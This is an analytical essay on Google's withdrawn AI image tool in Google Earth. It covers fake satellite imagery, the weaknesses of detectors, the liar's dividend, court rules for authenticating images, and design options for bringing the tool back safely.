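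None of the satellite collections described here includes fakes made with Nano Banana. GDD covers recent general-purpose models, including two versions of Flux 2, but none from Google. *ManipShield* (2025), a paper on detecting edits in all kinds of images, cites Nano Banana, but high accuracy on ordinary photographs would be little evidence of accuracy on satellite images. RSPaint is a better guide because it does a similar job to Nano Banana, and the results for it are discouraging. Still, Nano Banana 2's traces could be easier or harder to find than RSPaint's, and a detector trained on its pictures would probably improve quickly.

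### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can flag more real images than fakes if fakes are rare. Suppose a news agency checks 10,000 satellite images, of which 100 are fake. If its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real images, it will flag 95 fakes and 495 real images.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
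| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 590 pictures, but only 95 of them, about 16%, are fake. An editor who reported every flagged picture as a fake would be wrong about 495 genuine ones.

This problem may not show up in research papers because their test sets are often half fake. If 5,000 of the 10,000 images were fake, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right.

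The 95% and 5% are also optimistic. In the hardest GDD test, DINOv3-sup caught 72% of the fakes and flagged 7% of the real images. On the agency's pictures, it would raise 72 correct alarms and 693 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

The detector in the first example would still save a lot of work. If checking an image by hand takes 20 minutes, checking all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, while checking the 590 flagged ones would take just under 200. The agency would miss five fakes if its staff recognised the other 95.

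An alarm is much more likely to be right when there is already a reason to doubt the picture. If the agency ran the detector only on pictures with no known supplier, and half of those were fake, 95% of the alarms would be right, as in the test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures. The detector would add little for the hospital picture, though, because the lorry at the roundabout had already shown that it was fake.

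## How fakes cast doubt on genuine images

The detector in the last example would wrongly flag 495 genuine images. If one of them showed a bombed hospital, whoever bombed it could cite the result to claim the image was fake. They could also call the image AI-generated without running any software. The experts' second objection to Google's tool was that, besides helping people make fakes, it would help people deny real evidence.

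### The liar's dividend

Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a paper they first posted in 2018, which dealt mainly with video and audio. They argued that once people know software can fake a recording convincingly, someone caught on a genuine recording can try to escape blame by calling it a fake.

The same thing could happen with a satellite image. Suppose an air force destroys a block of flats. A commercial satellite photographs the rubble the next morning, and a newspaper publishes the image beside one from the week before. Many readers have already heard that anyone can add a crater to a real view by typing a sentence. A military spokesman then says the image of the rubble is AI-generated.

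He offers no evidence and doesn't have to persuade anyone that the flats are still standing. His supporters have a reason to dismiss the image, and some undecided readers conclude that they can't tell whether it's real. The newspaper gets the original file from the satellite company, finds an image of the same rubble from a second satellite and publishes both. But that takes four days, and by then fewer people are paying attention.

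The denial is very weak evidence that the image is fake, because the spokesman would call it AI-generated whether it was real or fake. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance that the image was fake should still think so after hearing him. A lying spokesman gains only if people give his denial more weight than it deserves, or if news about AI tools has already made them think a fake is more likely.

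Chesney and Citron noticed that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Warnings about the Google Earth tool could therefore also have helped liars, since many people who saw Van Ess's post would probably never have heard of the button otherwise. This is a poor reason to withhold warnings, because forgers could learn about the tool from Google's own announcement.

A liar can also discredit a genuine picture by making a bad fake of it. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. In April 2024, somebody used AI to give him a third leg, and the altered version then circulated as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An investigator traced the original, but the altered version kept circulating. A forger could do the same with a real satellite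 image of a bombed building by adding an absurd mistake and then pointing to it as proof that the image is fake.

### What the experts predicted

The experts' claims differed a lot in strength. In a note that Hong quotes, Van Ess wrote that an official could dismiss a genuine photograph of an atrocity as AI without needing the tool: "He needs everyone to know the tool exists." This is hard to dispute, but it is true of any well-known image generator. It also means Google couldn't undo this harm by withdrawing the tool, because people would still remember it.

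Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that governments would now be more likely to call real satellite images fake, which would undermine public trust. The Federation of American Scientists thought that the tool's mere existence would make such denials easier for anyone, including "your uncle at Thanksgiving". It also worried about its own work, because analysts would lose one of their best ways to challenge a government's account if people accepted that any satellite image could be a deepfake.

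Ross Burley of the Centre for Information Resilience told AFP that trust in satellite images "could be irrevocably damaged overnight". In a post quoted by Axios, OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly two million followers, said the damage had already happened and accused Google of "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery".

Ed Parsons, who used to work at Google, argued that if anything on the screen can be AI-generated, nothing on it can be trusted, in a passage quoted in The Map Room's *Geospatial Trust Is Hard to Win and Terrifyingly Easy to Lose* (2026). That doesn't follow, since shops still accept cash even though banknotes can be forged, because forgeries are rare and there are ways to check for them. Google's tool also did not alter the shared map.

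*Adding an AI tool to Google Earth shook our trust in maps* (Cheshire, 2026) takes some comfort from how quickly Google gave in. Its author, James Cheshire, is a professor of cartography at University College London. His main concern was that edited views are harder to check than wholly generated images. In the full text on Stuff, he describes asking ChatGPT for a satellite image of a flooded London. Misshapen buildings and crooked roads showed that it was fake, whereas a fake made from a real view would have had no such errors outside the altered part.

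Cheshire's own history of maps suggests that trust in them is quite hard to destroy. In the 1790s, the mapmaker James Rennell drew a long chain of West African mountains, the Mountains of Kong, after hearing about them from the explorer Mungo Park. A French officer proved in 1887–88 that they did not exist, but Cheshire found them in the index of an Oxford atlas from 1936. People kept trusting atlases that had contained an imaginary mountain range for over a century. But few of those readers are likely to have known about the mistake, whereas Google's tool made international news.

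### Do false denials work?

The best evidence comes from research on political scandals. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or a video, then saw randomly chosen responses that the politician might have given.

Some of these responses claimed that the story was misinformation. One version was that nobody could know what was true with so much fake material around. Another tried to rally the politician's supporters against the opponents supposedly behind the story. For comparison, other participants saw an apology or no response.

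The scandals were real, so every claim that they were misinformation was false. The claims raised support for the politician among voters of different parties when the scandal was reported in writing, and they raised it more than apologising or staying silent did. They had little effect when the scandal was reported on video. They also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

A satellite image falls between a written report and a video. Anyone can recognise a collapsed block of flats from above, but other images need explaining. In late 2025, researchers at Yale published satellite evidence of mass killings in the Sudanese city of El-Fasher. The images showed clusters of objects and dark stains on the ground, according to EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content*. Most viewers needed the researchers to tell them that these were bodies and blood. A denial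 is probably more effective against that kind of image, because the viewer relies on a written explanation. Schiff and colleagues did their surveys before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may now give less protection against denials.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, got a different result for video. They showed people an authentic political speech and told some of them that it was misinformation or disinformation. Three days later, in a second wave with 788 participants, the false accusation still made the speech less credible but didn't change people's views on the policy in it. The two studies may well be compatible, because people can become less sure about a recording without changing their political opinions.

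Two other studies looked at what happens when people hear about fakes but nobody denies anything. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that general warnings didn't help people recognise altered videos, but made them more likely to think a video was fake even when it was real. This is very close to Van Ess's argument that knowing about the tool is enough to make people doubt genuine images.

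Hoes and colleagues (2024) reported something similar in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false information, but also less likely to believe true information. News stories about the Google Earth tool were this kind of coverage, so they probably made some readers more suspicious of genuine satellite images, though it is not known for how long.

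None of these studies used a satellite image, and no published experiment seems to have tested the liar's dividend on one. The results give reasonable support to Van Ess's claim and to the idea that a government could gain from a false denial, but they don't show that public trust can collapse overnight.

### The bombed school in Minab

Politicians were already calling genuine pictures AI-generated before Google launched its tool. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) reports at least 147 deaths, including at least 121 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

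Satellite images of the damage were available within days. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used pictures from Planet that suggested the United States had been attacking a military complex next to the school, possibly with outdated information about its targets.

On 14 July, a Fox News reporter asked President Trump about images from the strike site that appeared to show fragments of American Tomahawk missiles, and whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump replied that it was possible, but that it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* (Novak, 2026) reports the exchange and quotes an earlier remark by Trump: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

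There was plenty of evidence against him. Four photographs of missile fragments at the school were authentic, according to Snopes' *Images show fragments of U.S.-made missile at bombed Iranian girls' school*. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from pictures and video, identified a Tomahawk in footage of a second wave of strikes. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites three sources who said that the American military's early damage assessments had pointed to American responsibility within a week.

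This looks like an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, whatever Trump believed. But he was answering a question about photographs of fragments and didn't mention the satellite images. He also spoke 16 days before Google added its button, so the tool can't have prompted his remarks.

The other side's pictures of Minab were doubted too. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves dug for the children, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed it was authentic. According to an article that SztupY (2026) reposted, Gemini also misidentified the picture as an aerial view of a mass burial in Turkey, more than 2,000 kilometres away, after the 2023 earthquake.

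Of these cases, this one is the closest to a satellite image, since it is apparently a view from above. It also shows that the accusation doesn't have to come from a government. People accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the embroidered text on his blanket was garbled. *Gaza and the rise of synthetic militarism* (Kuntsman and Stein, 2026) examines such accusations when a state's supporters direct them at its victims.

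In Tech Policy Press, shirin anlen and Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS reported that people had dismissed genuine evidence as AI-generated during the Iran war. They warned that satellite images could be dismissed next, but gave no example. There seems to be no documented case, before or after 30 July, of an official calling a genuine satellite image AI-generated.

AI gives officials another excuse to reject satellite images, but they have dismissed such evidence without it. In April 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine had staged the bodies found in Bucha after Russian troops left. Images from Maxar, the satellite company now called Vantor, showed dark shapes in the same places on the street weeks earlier, while Russian troops still held the town. Russia kept saying that the killings were staged.

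Falsely calling a satellite image fake may also be riskier than saying the same of a phone photograph, because the claim may be easier to disprove. The satellite company can produce its original file, and a competitor may have photographed the same street that week. A phone photograph often has only one source, who may be dead or in hiding.

### Was the damage "catastrophic"?

OSINTtechnical described the damage as catastrophic before anyone had had time to measure it, and nobody seems to have measured trust in Google Earth since. A survey now would be hard to interpret without a similar one from before the launch, because people might already have become more suspicious during the Iran war.

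People already had reason to doubt images of the war. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* describes a New York Times investigation that found more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the war's first two weeks, with a combined audience of millions. The Google Earth tool came five months later and was available for about a day, and no picture from it is known to have fooled many people. It probably did no more damage to the credibility of satellite images than the war had.

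Investigators also still relied on satellite images and online maps. In August, Yle and Strick used them to expose the copied trees on Yandex's map. In the autumn, the American government was still pressing satellite companies to withhold detailed pictures of conflict zones. A government that wanted to hide the effects of its strikes would have had less reason to do this if the public had stopped believing such pictures. But this is only weak evidence that the public still believed them, because Iran could use a genuine image to choose targets whatever the public thought of it.

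Those restrictions may help liars more than Google's tool did. A spokesman can't easily deny bombing a block of flats when three companies have published photographs of the rubble, but his denial could go unrefuted for months if all three withhold their images.

There is also reason to trust Google's maps a little less. After the Yale findings on El-Fasher, people searched Google Maps for more bodies and bloodstains, and a TikTok video about what they found had nearly 10 million views within days. Belgian fact-checkers found the imagery dated from March 2024, more than a year before the massacre. Older Google Earth images from before the war showed the same stains, and the fact-checkers thought the place might be a cattle slaughterhouse, EBU Spotlight reports. More suspicion would have helped those viewers if it had led them to check the date rather than decide that everything was fake.

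The evidence so far does not justify calling the harm "catastrophic". A smaller harm is quite likely, and it could take years to show up. If an official in 2028 dismisses a real image by pointing out that Google once offered a tool for making fake ones, the tool will have made his denial a little easier.

### How courts decide whether an image is genuine

A court has to decide whether to admit an image as evidence, and it can't avoid the decision by saying that nobody knows what is real any more. Most legal systems have procedures for this that are much older than AI.

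The American ruling on Google Earth, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), is narrow. The federal appeals court considered the satellite image and its marker separately. The image was not hearsay because, like an ordinary photograph, it made no assertion. The marker did assert that the arrest coordinates were at that spot on the American side of the border, but the program had placed it automatically, and the hearsay rules cover only statements by people. The result would have been different if an agent had placed and labelled the marker by hand.

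The judges acknowledged that a machine can malfunction and that somebody can tamper with it. They treated this as a question of authentication, which means showing that evidence is what the party presenting it claims. For example, a Google Earth programmer or a witness who often uses the program could testify that it places markers accurately. Lizarraga-Tirado had not objected on that ground, so the court didn't rule on it.

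By the same reasoning, the hearsay rules might not keep out an AI-generated image of a crater, since a program drew it. Courts would have to rely on the authentication requirement to exclude it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a picture needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

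The supplier can usually provide the strongest evidence that a satellite image is genuine. An employee can explain which satellite took the picture and when, and how the company processed and stored the file. Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been enough to authenticate electronic records of this kind without a witness. A Google Earth screenshot has less evidence to support it, but the other side can check it by opening the program and going to the same place and date. A screenshot from before 30 July 2026 can't contain a picture from the withdrawn tool, though somebody could have altered it with other software.

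International courts have dealt with outright denials. Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general tried over the 1995 Srebrenica massacre, disputed aerial images supplied by the United States. His complaint was fair, because the United States had not allowed witnesses to discuss how it made the images. The judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal still accepted them in their 2012 judgment. There was also physical evidence, because investigators had found mass graves by digging where such images showed disturbed earth.

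### The Berkeley Protocol

Human rights investigators often find their evidence online, long before any trial and without a satellite company to vouch for it. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN human rights office wrote a guide for this work, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*. They released it in December 2020, before the current image generators existed.

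Under the Protocol, an investigator who finds an overhead picture of a burnt village on social media saves the picture and the whole page, and records the web address, any metadata, the time and her own name. She also calculates a hash, a long number that software derives from the file. If anyone later changes even one pixel, the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. From then on, she keeps a record of everyone who handles the file.

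The hash proves that the file hasn't changed since she saved it, but not that the picture was genuine, because a fake image of a nuclear plant can be hashed too. To check whether a picture is genuine, investigators following the Protocol examine its source, the technical properties of the file and the content of the picture. They also compare the content with other evidence, as in the hospital example.

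A record of who had a file and when doesn't stop a government from lying to the public on the first day. It helps later, when a defence lawyer suggests that somebody altered the file and the investigator can use the record to respond.

### Proposed American rules for AI evidence

The body that drafts the federal rules of evidence has considered two changes for AI. It published the first, a proposed Rule 707, in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. When a party offers a machine's conclusions without an expert witness, the rule would require the judge to apply the tests used for human experts, including whether the method is reliable and suits the facts of the case.

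Rule 707 covers material that everyone agrees a machine produced, so it is not really about deepfakes, but it could still matter for disputed satellite images. A lawyer would probably have to satisfy the rule to show the jury a detector's result, such as "99.2% real", without calling an expert. That might be difficult, given how badly detectors did on unfamiliar satellite images.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), deals with fakes directly. A party who claims that AI fabricated an item of evidence would first have to present enough evidence to support that claim. If it did, the side offering the item would have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. The drafters decided to keep this text in reserve instead of publishing it, partly because few deepfake disputes had reached the courts.

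Rule 901(c) would make the liar's dividend harder to exploit in court. The spokesman could not simply claim that an image was AI-generated. He would need evidence, such as a lorry that had not moved in ten months. Judges can already be sceptical of unsupported denials. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers argued that they couldn't confirm some of Elon Musk's recorded statements because he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The California judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person disown what he had said.

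Neither rule is in force. On the normal timetable, Rule 707 could take effect no earlier than December 2027.

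## Google's decision to withdraw the tool and the options for its return

Google explained the withdrawal in a four-sentence statement. In the version added to Horowitz's launch post, which The Map Room reproduces in full, Google acknowledged that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". It said that professionals had found the tool useful, but that screenshots had appeared to break its policies, and that it was rolling the tool back. It added that the generated images "didn't appear in the main Google Earth experience for others to see" and had carried watermarks.

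### What Google's reasons answer

In its remark about trust, Google concedes Van Ess's main point, that a fake made in Google Earth gains credibility from the map. But people trusted Google Earth just as much the day before the launch, so the remark doesn't explain why Google released the tool on Thursday. It also fits badly with Google's promise of stronger guardrails. These might reduce the number of harmful pictures, but any fake that got past them would still come from a program people trust. In Tech Policy Press, anlen and Gregory ask whether guardrails are enough when the tool itself undermines that trust.

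Google didn't say which screenshots seemed to violate its policies. Its misinformation policy forbids misleading people, and NPR's picture of a flooded Capitol didn't do that, because NPR labeled it as AI-generated. Google may have seen other pictures that people were presenting as real, or it may have counted the journalists' demonstrations as violations. Either way, Google objected to what users had shared, while its critics thought the tool shouldn't have made such pictures at all.

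Professionals' useful work with the tool is a reason to bring it back. Such work is plausible, even though Google gave no names or numbers. Malagis' *Google Earth's Nano Banana Debacle*, an article on a mapping site, calls the tool good and its intended uses legitimate. But the tool was available for only about a day, so most professionals can hardly have done more than try it out.

Google was right that the fakes stayed off the shared map. The Next Web repeats Van Ess's observation that removing a real building from Google Earth takes a government request, while adding a fake one took a one-sentence prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, because a government request changes the map for everyone and the prompt changed only one user's picture.

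Google's wording leaves a small gap, however, because its instructions ruled out direct sharing only "outside of Google Earth". Users could save a generated picture in a project, and people can share Google Earth projects by link. Presumably, a user could have sent a colleague a project with a picture of a fake nuclear plant attached to a pin, and the colleague would have seen it inside Google Earth.

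More importantly, a fake doesn't have to be on the shared map to mislead people on social media. Google's reasons also don't address the liar's dividend, which depends on people knowing that such tools exist.

### Incident or hazard?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harm and near misses involving AI. In 2024, it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, human rights violations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

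The OECD monitor's entry, *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns*, classes the episode as an incident. Its AI-written explanation is that people used the tool to create and share false images, which can mislead the public and harm communities, and that the harm had already happened because the images "were circulated and violated policies". The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

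The reported facts don't support the incident classification very well. Google had said only that the images "appear" to violate its policies, and a picture can break a company's rules without harming anyone. The widely seen images were mostly warnings, so their circulation doesn't count as harm either. The best evidence for an incident is the GeoConfirmed post quoted by The Straits Times, which described misuse but identified no victims.

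The OECD's definition includes indirect harm, so a loss of trust in genuine satellite images might count as harm to communities, but nobody has measured such a loss. On the public evidence, the episode was a hazard, although it would become an incident if even one fake from the tool had caused a panic or led to an attack. The label matters because people who use the database to count how often AI has caused harm would include this case, even though nobody has shown that it caused any.

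### What is known about testing before launch

On launch day, Evan Hill of the Washington Post asked whether Google had red-teamed the tool, saying he thought the possibilities for misuse were "literally boundless". NPR quotes his post but no answer from Google, and Google doesn't seem to have answered since. Its public statements describe safeguards but don't mention any tests of the Google Earth tool. It is therefore unknown whether anyone at Google tried to make a fake nuclear plant before the launch, or what the company decided if someone did.

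A company can test such a tool and still miss that its pictures can be used to deceive people. If a red team types 500 prompts and checks each picture against a list of forbidden content, a nuclear plant in a desert passes because it breaks no rule on the list. Testers would probably find the problem within a morning if they had to convince a newsroom that Iran had built a secret reactor, and could take screenshots, crop them and write captions.

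People who check images for a living would be good at the second kind of test. anlen and Gregory argue that Google would have identified the likely abuses before launch if it had properly consulted the media and civil society groups. This is convincing, because their organisation, WITNESS, had warned in 2024 about AI-generated evidence of military operations and damaged infrastructure at real places, and because outsiders found the problem within hours in July. The Federation of American Scientists went further and wrote that the tool's development suggested "a degree of negligence". That may be fair, but it is hard to judge without knowing what Google tested.

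anlen and Gregory want companies to show that such products are safe before releasing them worldwide. A cheaper precaution would have been to start small, as Google has done with other AI features in Google Earth. Ask Google Earth, which answers questions about the map, was available only in the United States and in English when Google launched it in September 2025. Google extended it to six more countries the following May. Another feature, which searches satellite and aerial images for patterns such as algae in rivers, went only to American users on the two paid plans. Yet Google offered the image tool to web users worldwide on the first day. A trial with a few hundred planners, teachers and fact-checkers would very likely have produced the same complaints, with far fewer people able to make fakes in the meantime.

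### The tool's status in December 2026

The tool was almost certainly still unavailable in early December 2026, four months after Google withdrew it. Google did not announce its return in the Google Earth release notes, which run to 30 November, but that alone proves little because it had not announced the launch there either. Google also publishes a list of experimental Google Earth features, and image generation was not on it in late November, although the July instructions had called the tool experimental. Google could have made it a regular feature, but it normally announces such changes in the release notes. There also seem to be no news reports of a return.

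Google hasn't said when the tool will come back, or promised that it will. Android Authority reported that Google "plans to bring it back" with stricter guardrails. The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* said only that it wouldn't return until stronger safeguards were in place. Google said it was rolling the tool back "while" it worked on guardrails, which implies a return but doesn't commit to one. When Hong asked in August whether the tool would return, Google didn't immediately respond.

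The Next Web compares the episode to February 2024, when Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate. Google began restoring that ability about six months later, starting with paying customers. A similar delay would bring the Google Earth tool back around the end of January 2027. In 2024, Google could try to fix the problem with better training because the model had made pictures that users hadn't asked for. The Google Earth tool, however, mostly made what people asked for, so better training would only make the fakes more convincing.

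### Blocking sensitive places and events

Most critics of the tool didn't propose a safer design, and Google hasn't explained what its stronger guardrails would be. With any guardrails, a forger can still take a screenshot of the real map and edit it in another program. A safeguard in Google Earth can only remove the added convenience of making the fake there and keep Google's name off it. The safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable, because the tool gives a forger no advantage if getting around the safeguard takes as long as using another image generator.

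Google's published approach was to block harmful topics, but this can't catch a harmless-looking picture with a false caption. Google could also refuse to edit views of certain places. Banning all edits to views of Gaza, Iran, Russia, Syria and Ukraine would have stopped ten of the testers' 26 scenes, including all three nuclear sites, but not the explosion in Paris or the flooded Capitol.

Blocking edits at a list of individual sites would be narrower, but it could reveal the sites it was meant to protect. A user could ask the tool to add a tree to one field after another and note where it refused, much as Yandex's blurs showed people where the military bases were. The list would also be incomplete, because it would probably omit places like the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which few people outside Minab had heard of before the strike.

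Banning whole countries avoids this but excludes some of the people with the best reasons to use the tool. A planner in Kharkiv could not show residents their street rebuilt, even though a planner in Tokyo could redesign an undamaged one. Most teachers would lose little, though a history teacher might want to show Palmyra in Syria before its ruin.

Temporary blocks would disrupt honest work less. After an earthquake or an air strike, Google could switch off the tool for the surrounding area for two weeks. This would stop forgers from using it to exaggerate the damage that evening, and architects can usually wait two weeks. But it wouldn't prevent fakes of invented events, such as AFP's explosion in Paris, because there would be no real event to trigger the block.

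### A large label across the picture

According to Tech Brew, the Gemini mark on the July pictures was easy to crop out. Google could instead repeat the words "AI-generated" in pale letters across the whole picture. Hong nearly proposes this when he writes that people will notice AI images only if they have a watermark over them.

Cropping out such a label would remove most of the scene. The label would also appear in every frame of a screen recording, the format in which Hive's detector failed to flag Van Ess's fake refugees. Viewers would see it without having to check for it, as they must with the invisible watermark, which Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* calls necessary but insufficient.

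A forger could ask another AI model to remove the lettering and fill in what was behind it. This would probably work on a field or a car park, but the forger might as well use that model for the whole forgery. A less obvious danger is that a government's supporters could copy the lettering onto a genuine picture of a bombed hospital, then circulate the picture as proof that Google's AI had generated the damage.

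An "AI-generated" label across the image would hardly bother teachers, and planners at public meetings should be telling residents that the picture is artificial anyway. Architects would lose the most, because the label would spoil the view of a proposed building that they want to show a client. Google might want to let paying customers remove the label, but this would also let forgers pay to remove it.

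### Drawings instead of photorealistic pictures

Google could also limit the tool to pencil sketches, watercolours or plain coloured shapes. No critic seems to have proposed this. It has a big advantage over a label because every part of the picture would look artificial, so a forger couldn't crop out the evidence. A drawing of a crater could still spread a false story, but hardly anyone would mistake it for a satellite image.

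Google would have to enforce the drawn style, because users would ask for photographs instead. It could add its own instruction to every prompt and have a second model reject results that looked too real. Some realistic pictures would still get through. A forger could give the drawing to another image model and ask for a photorealistic version, but that takes at least as much work as editing a screenshot of the real map.

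For many honest uses, a drawing would be good enough. Planners showed people sketches of parks and bike lanes long before AI. A watercolour of Pompeii might even be better for a class than the "hyper-realistic view" that Horowitz suggested, because students could more easily tell that it is a guess. But a drawing would disappoint the homeowner who wants to see a cabin beside a lake in evening light, or an architect whose competitors show their clients photorealistic pictures.

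Architects who need more detail have another option in Google Earth. In April 2026, Google added an experimental feature for importing 3D models into the web version, so an architect can place a finished design on the real site. Importing a model takes much longer than typing a prompt because somebody has to build the model first, but the architect controls the building's height and shape, so the AI can't add an extra storey.

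### Access for verified professionals

Google's praise for geospatial professionals suggests another compromise, which is to let only them use the tool. The company already has part of the system this would require. On 27 July, three days before the launch, it announced that "verified noncommercial professionals" could apply for credits towards its paid Google Earth plans. It has not proposed using this system to control access to image generation.

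Verifying users' identities would stop bored students and casual trolls. It would also let Google link each picture to a named customer, so a professional planner would have good reason not to post a fake missile base, since doing so could damage their career. Charging for the tool without checking identities wouldn't be enough, because a propaganda office can easily afford $75 a month.

A determined government could still register a small planning company and pass the checks, or buy someone else's account. Pictures made for legitimate purposes could also mislead people. If a verified engineer made a picture of a flooded town for an evacuation exercise, anyone who attended could photograph the screen and post it without explaining what it was for.

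Applying for access would be little trouble for architects at large firms, but a village council with one part-time planner might not bother. Google could verify a whole school at once so that teachers didn't have to apply individually. Homeowners would have no access. Neither would most independent researchers, the group that found the problems in July, unless Google counted them as professionals.

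### A separate product or permanent removal

Pixel Envy compared the tool to a made-up-word generator in the Oxford dictionary, which supports keeping invented material separate from reference works. Google could do this by moving the tool to a separate website with its own name and design. Users could then no longer record themselves moving from the real globe to a fake nuclear plant within one program.

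Google already has such a product. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* describes how to make and edit pictures with Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app, which has a "Create image" button. An architect can upload a screenshot of an empty lot and ask for a shopping district. Unlike the Google Earth tool, Gemini lets people download the result, so it is more convenient for presentations. But the architect loses the saved camera position and spends perhaps an extra minute on each picture.

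A separate product would mainly help investigators, who could again assume that Google Earth doesn't generate photorealistic scenes. They would still need to check screenshots for editing and remember that users can import their own 3D models. A separate product also wouldn't stop anyone from making a fake the way the Bahrain forger probably did.

GeoConfirmed, which thought the tool had hardly any use except disinformation, would presumably prefer Google never to bring it back in any form. As long as Gemini can edit screenshots, permanent removal would prevent almost exactly the same fakes as moving the tool elsewhere. If Google announced that the removal was permanent, investigators would also no longer have to check whether the button had returned before ruling out the tool as the source of a new picture.

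Permanent removal would also do honest users very little harm. No planner, teacher or architect had the tool long enough to depend on it, and they could go on using Gemini, 3D models and ordinary drawings. Moving the tool or removing it for good therefore seems better than restoring it with a stricter filter. If Google wants image generation inside Google Earth, limiting the tool to drawings would keep most of the benefit for planners and teachers without producing anything that looks like a satellite image.
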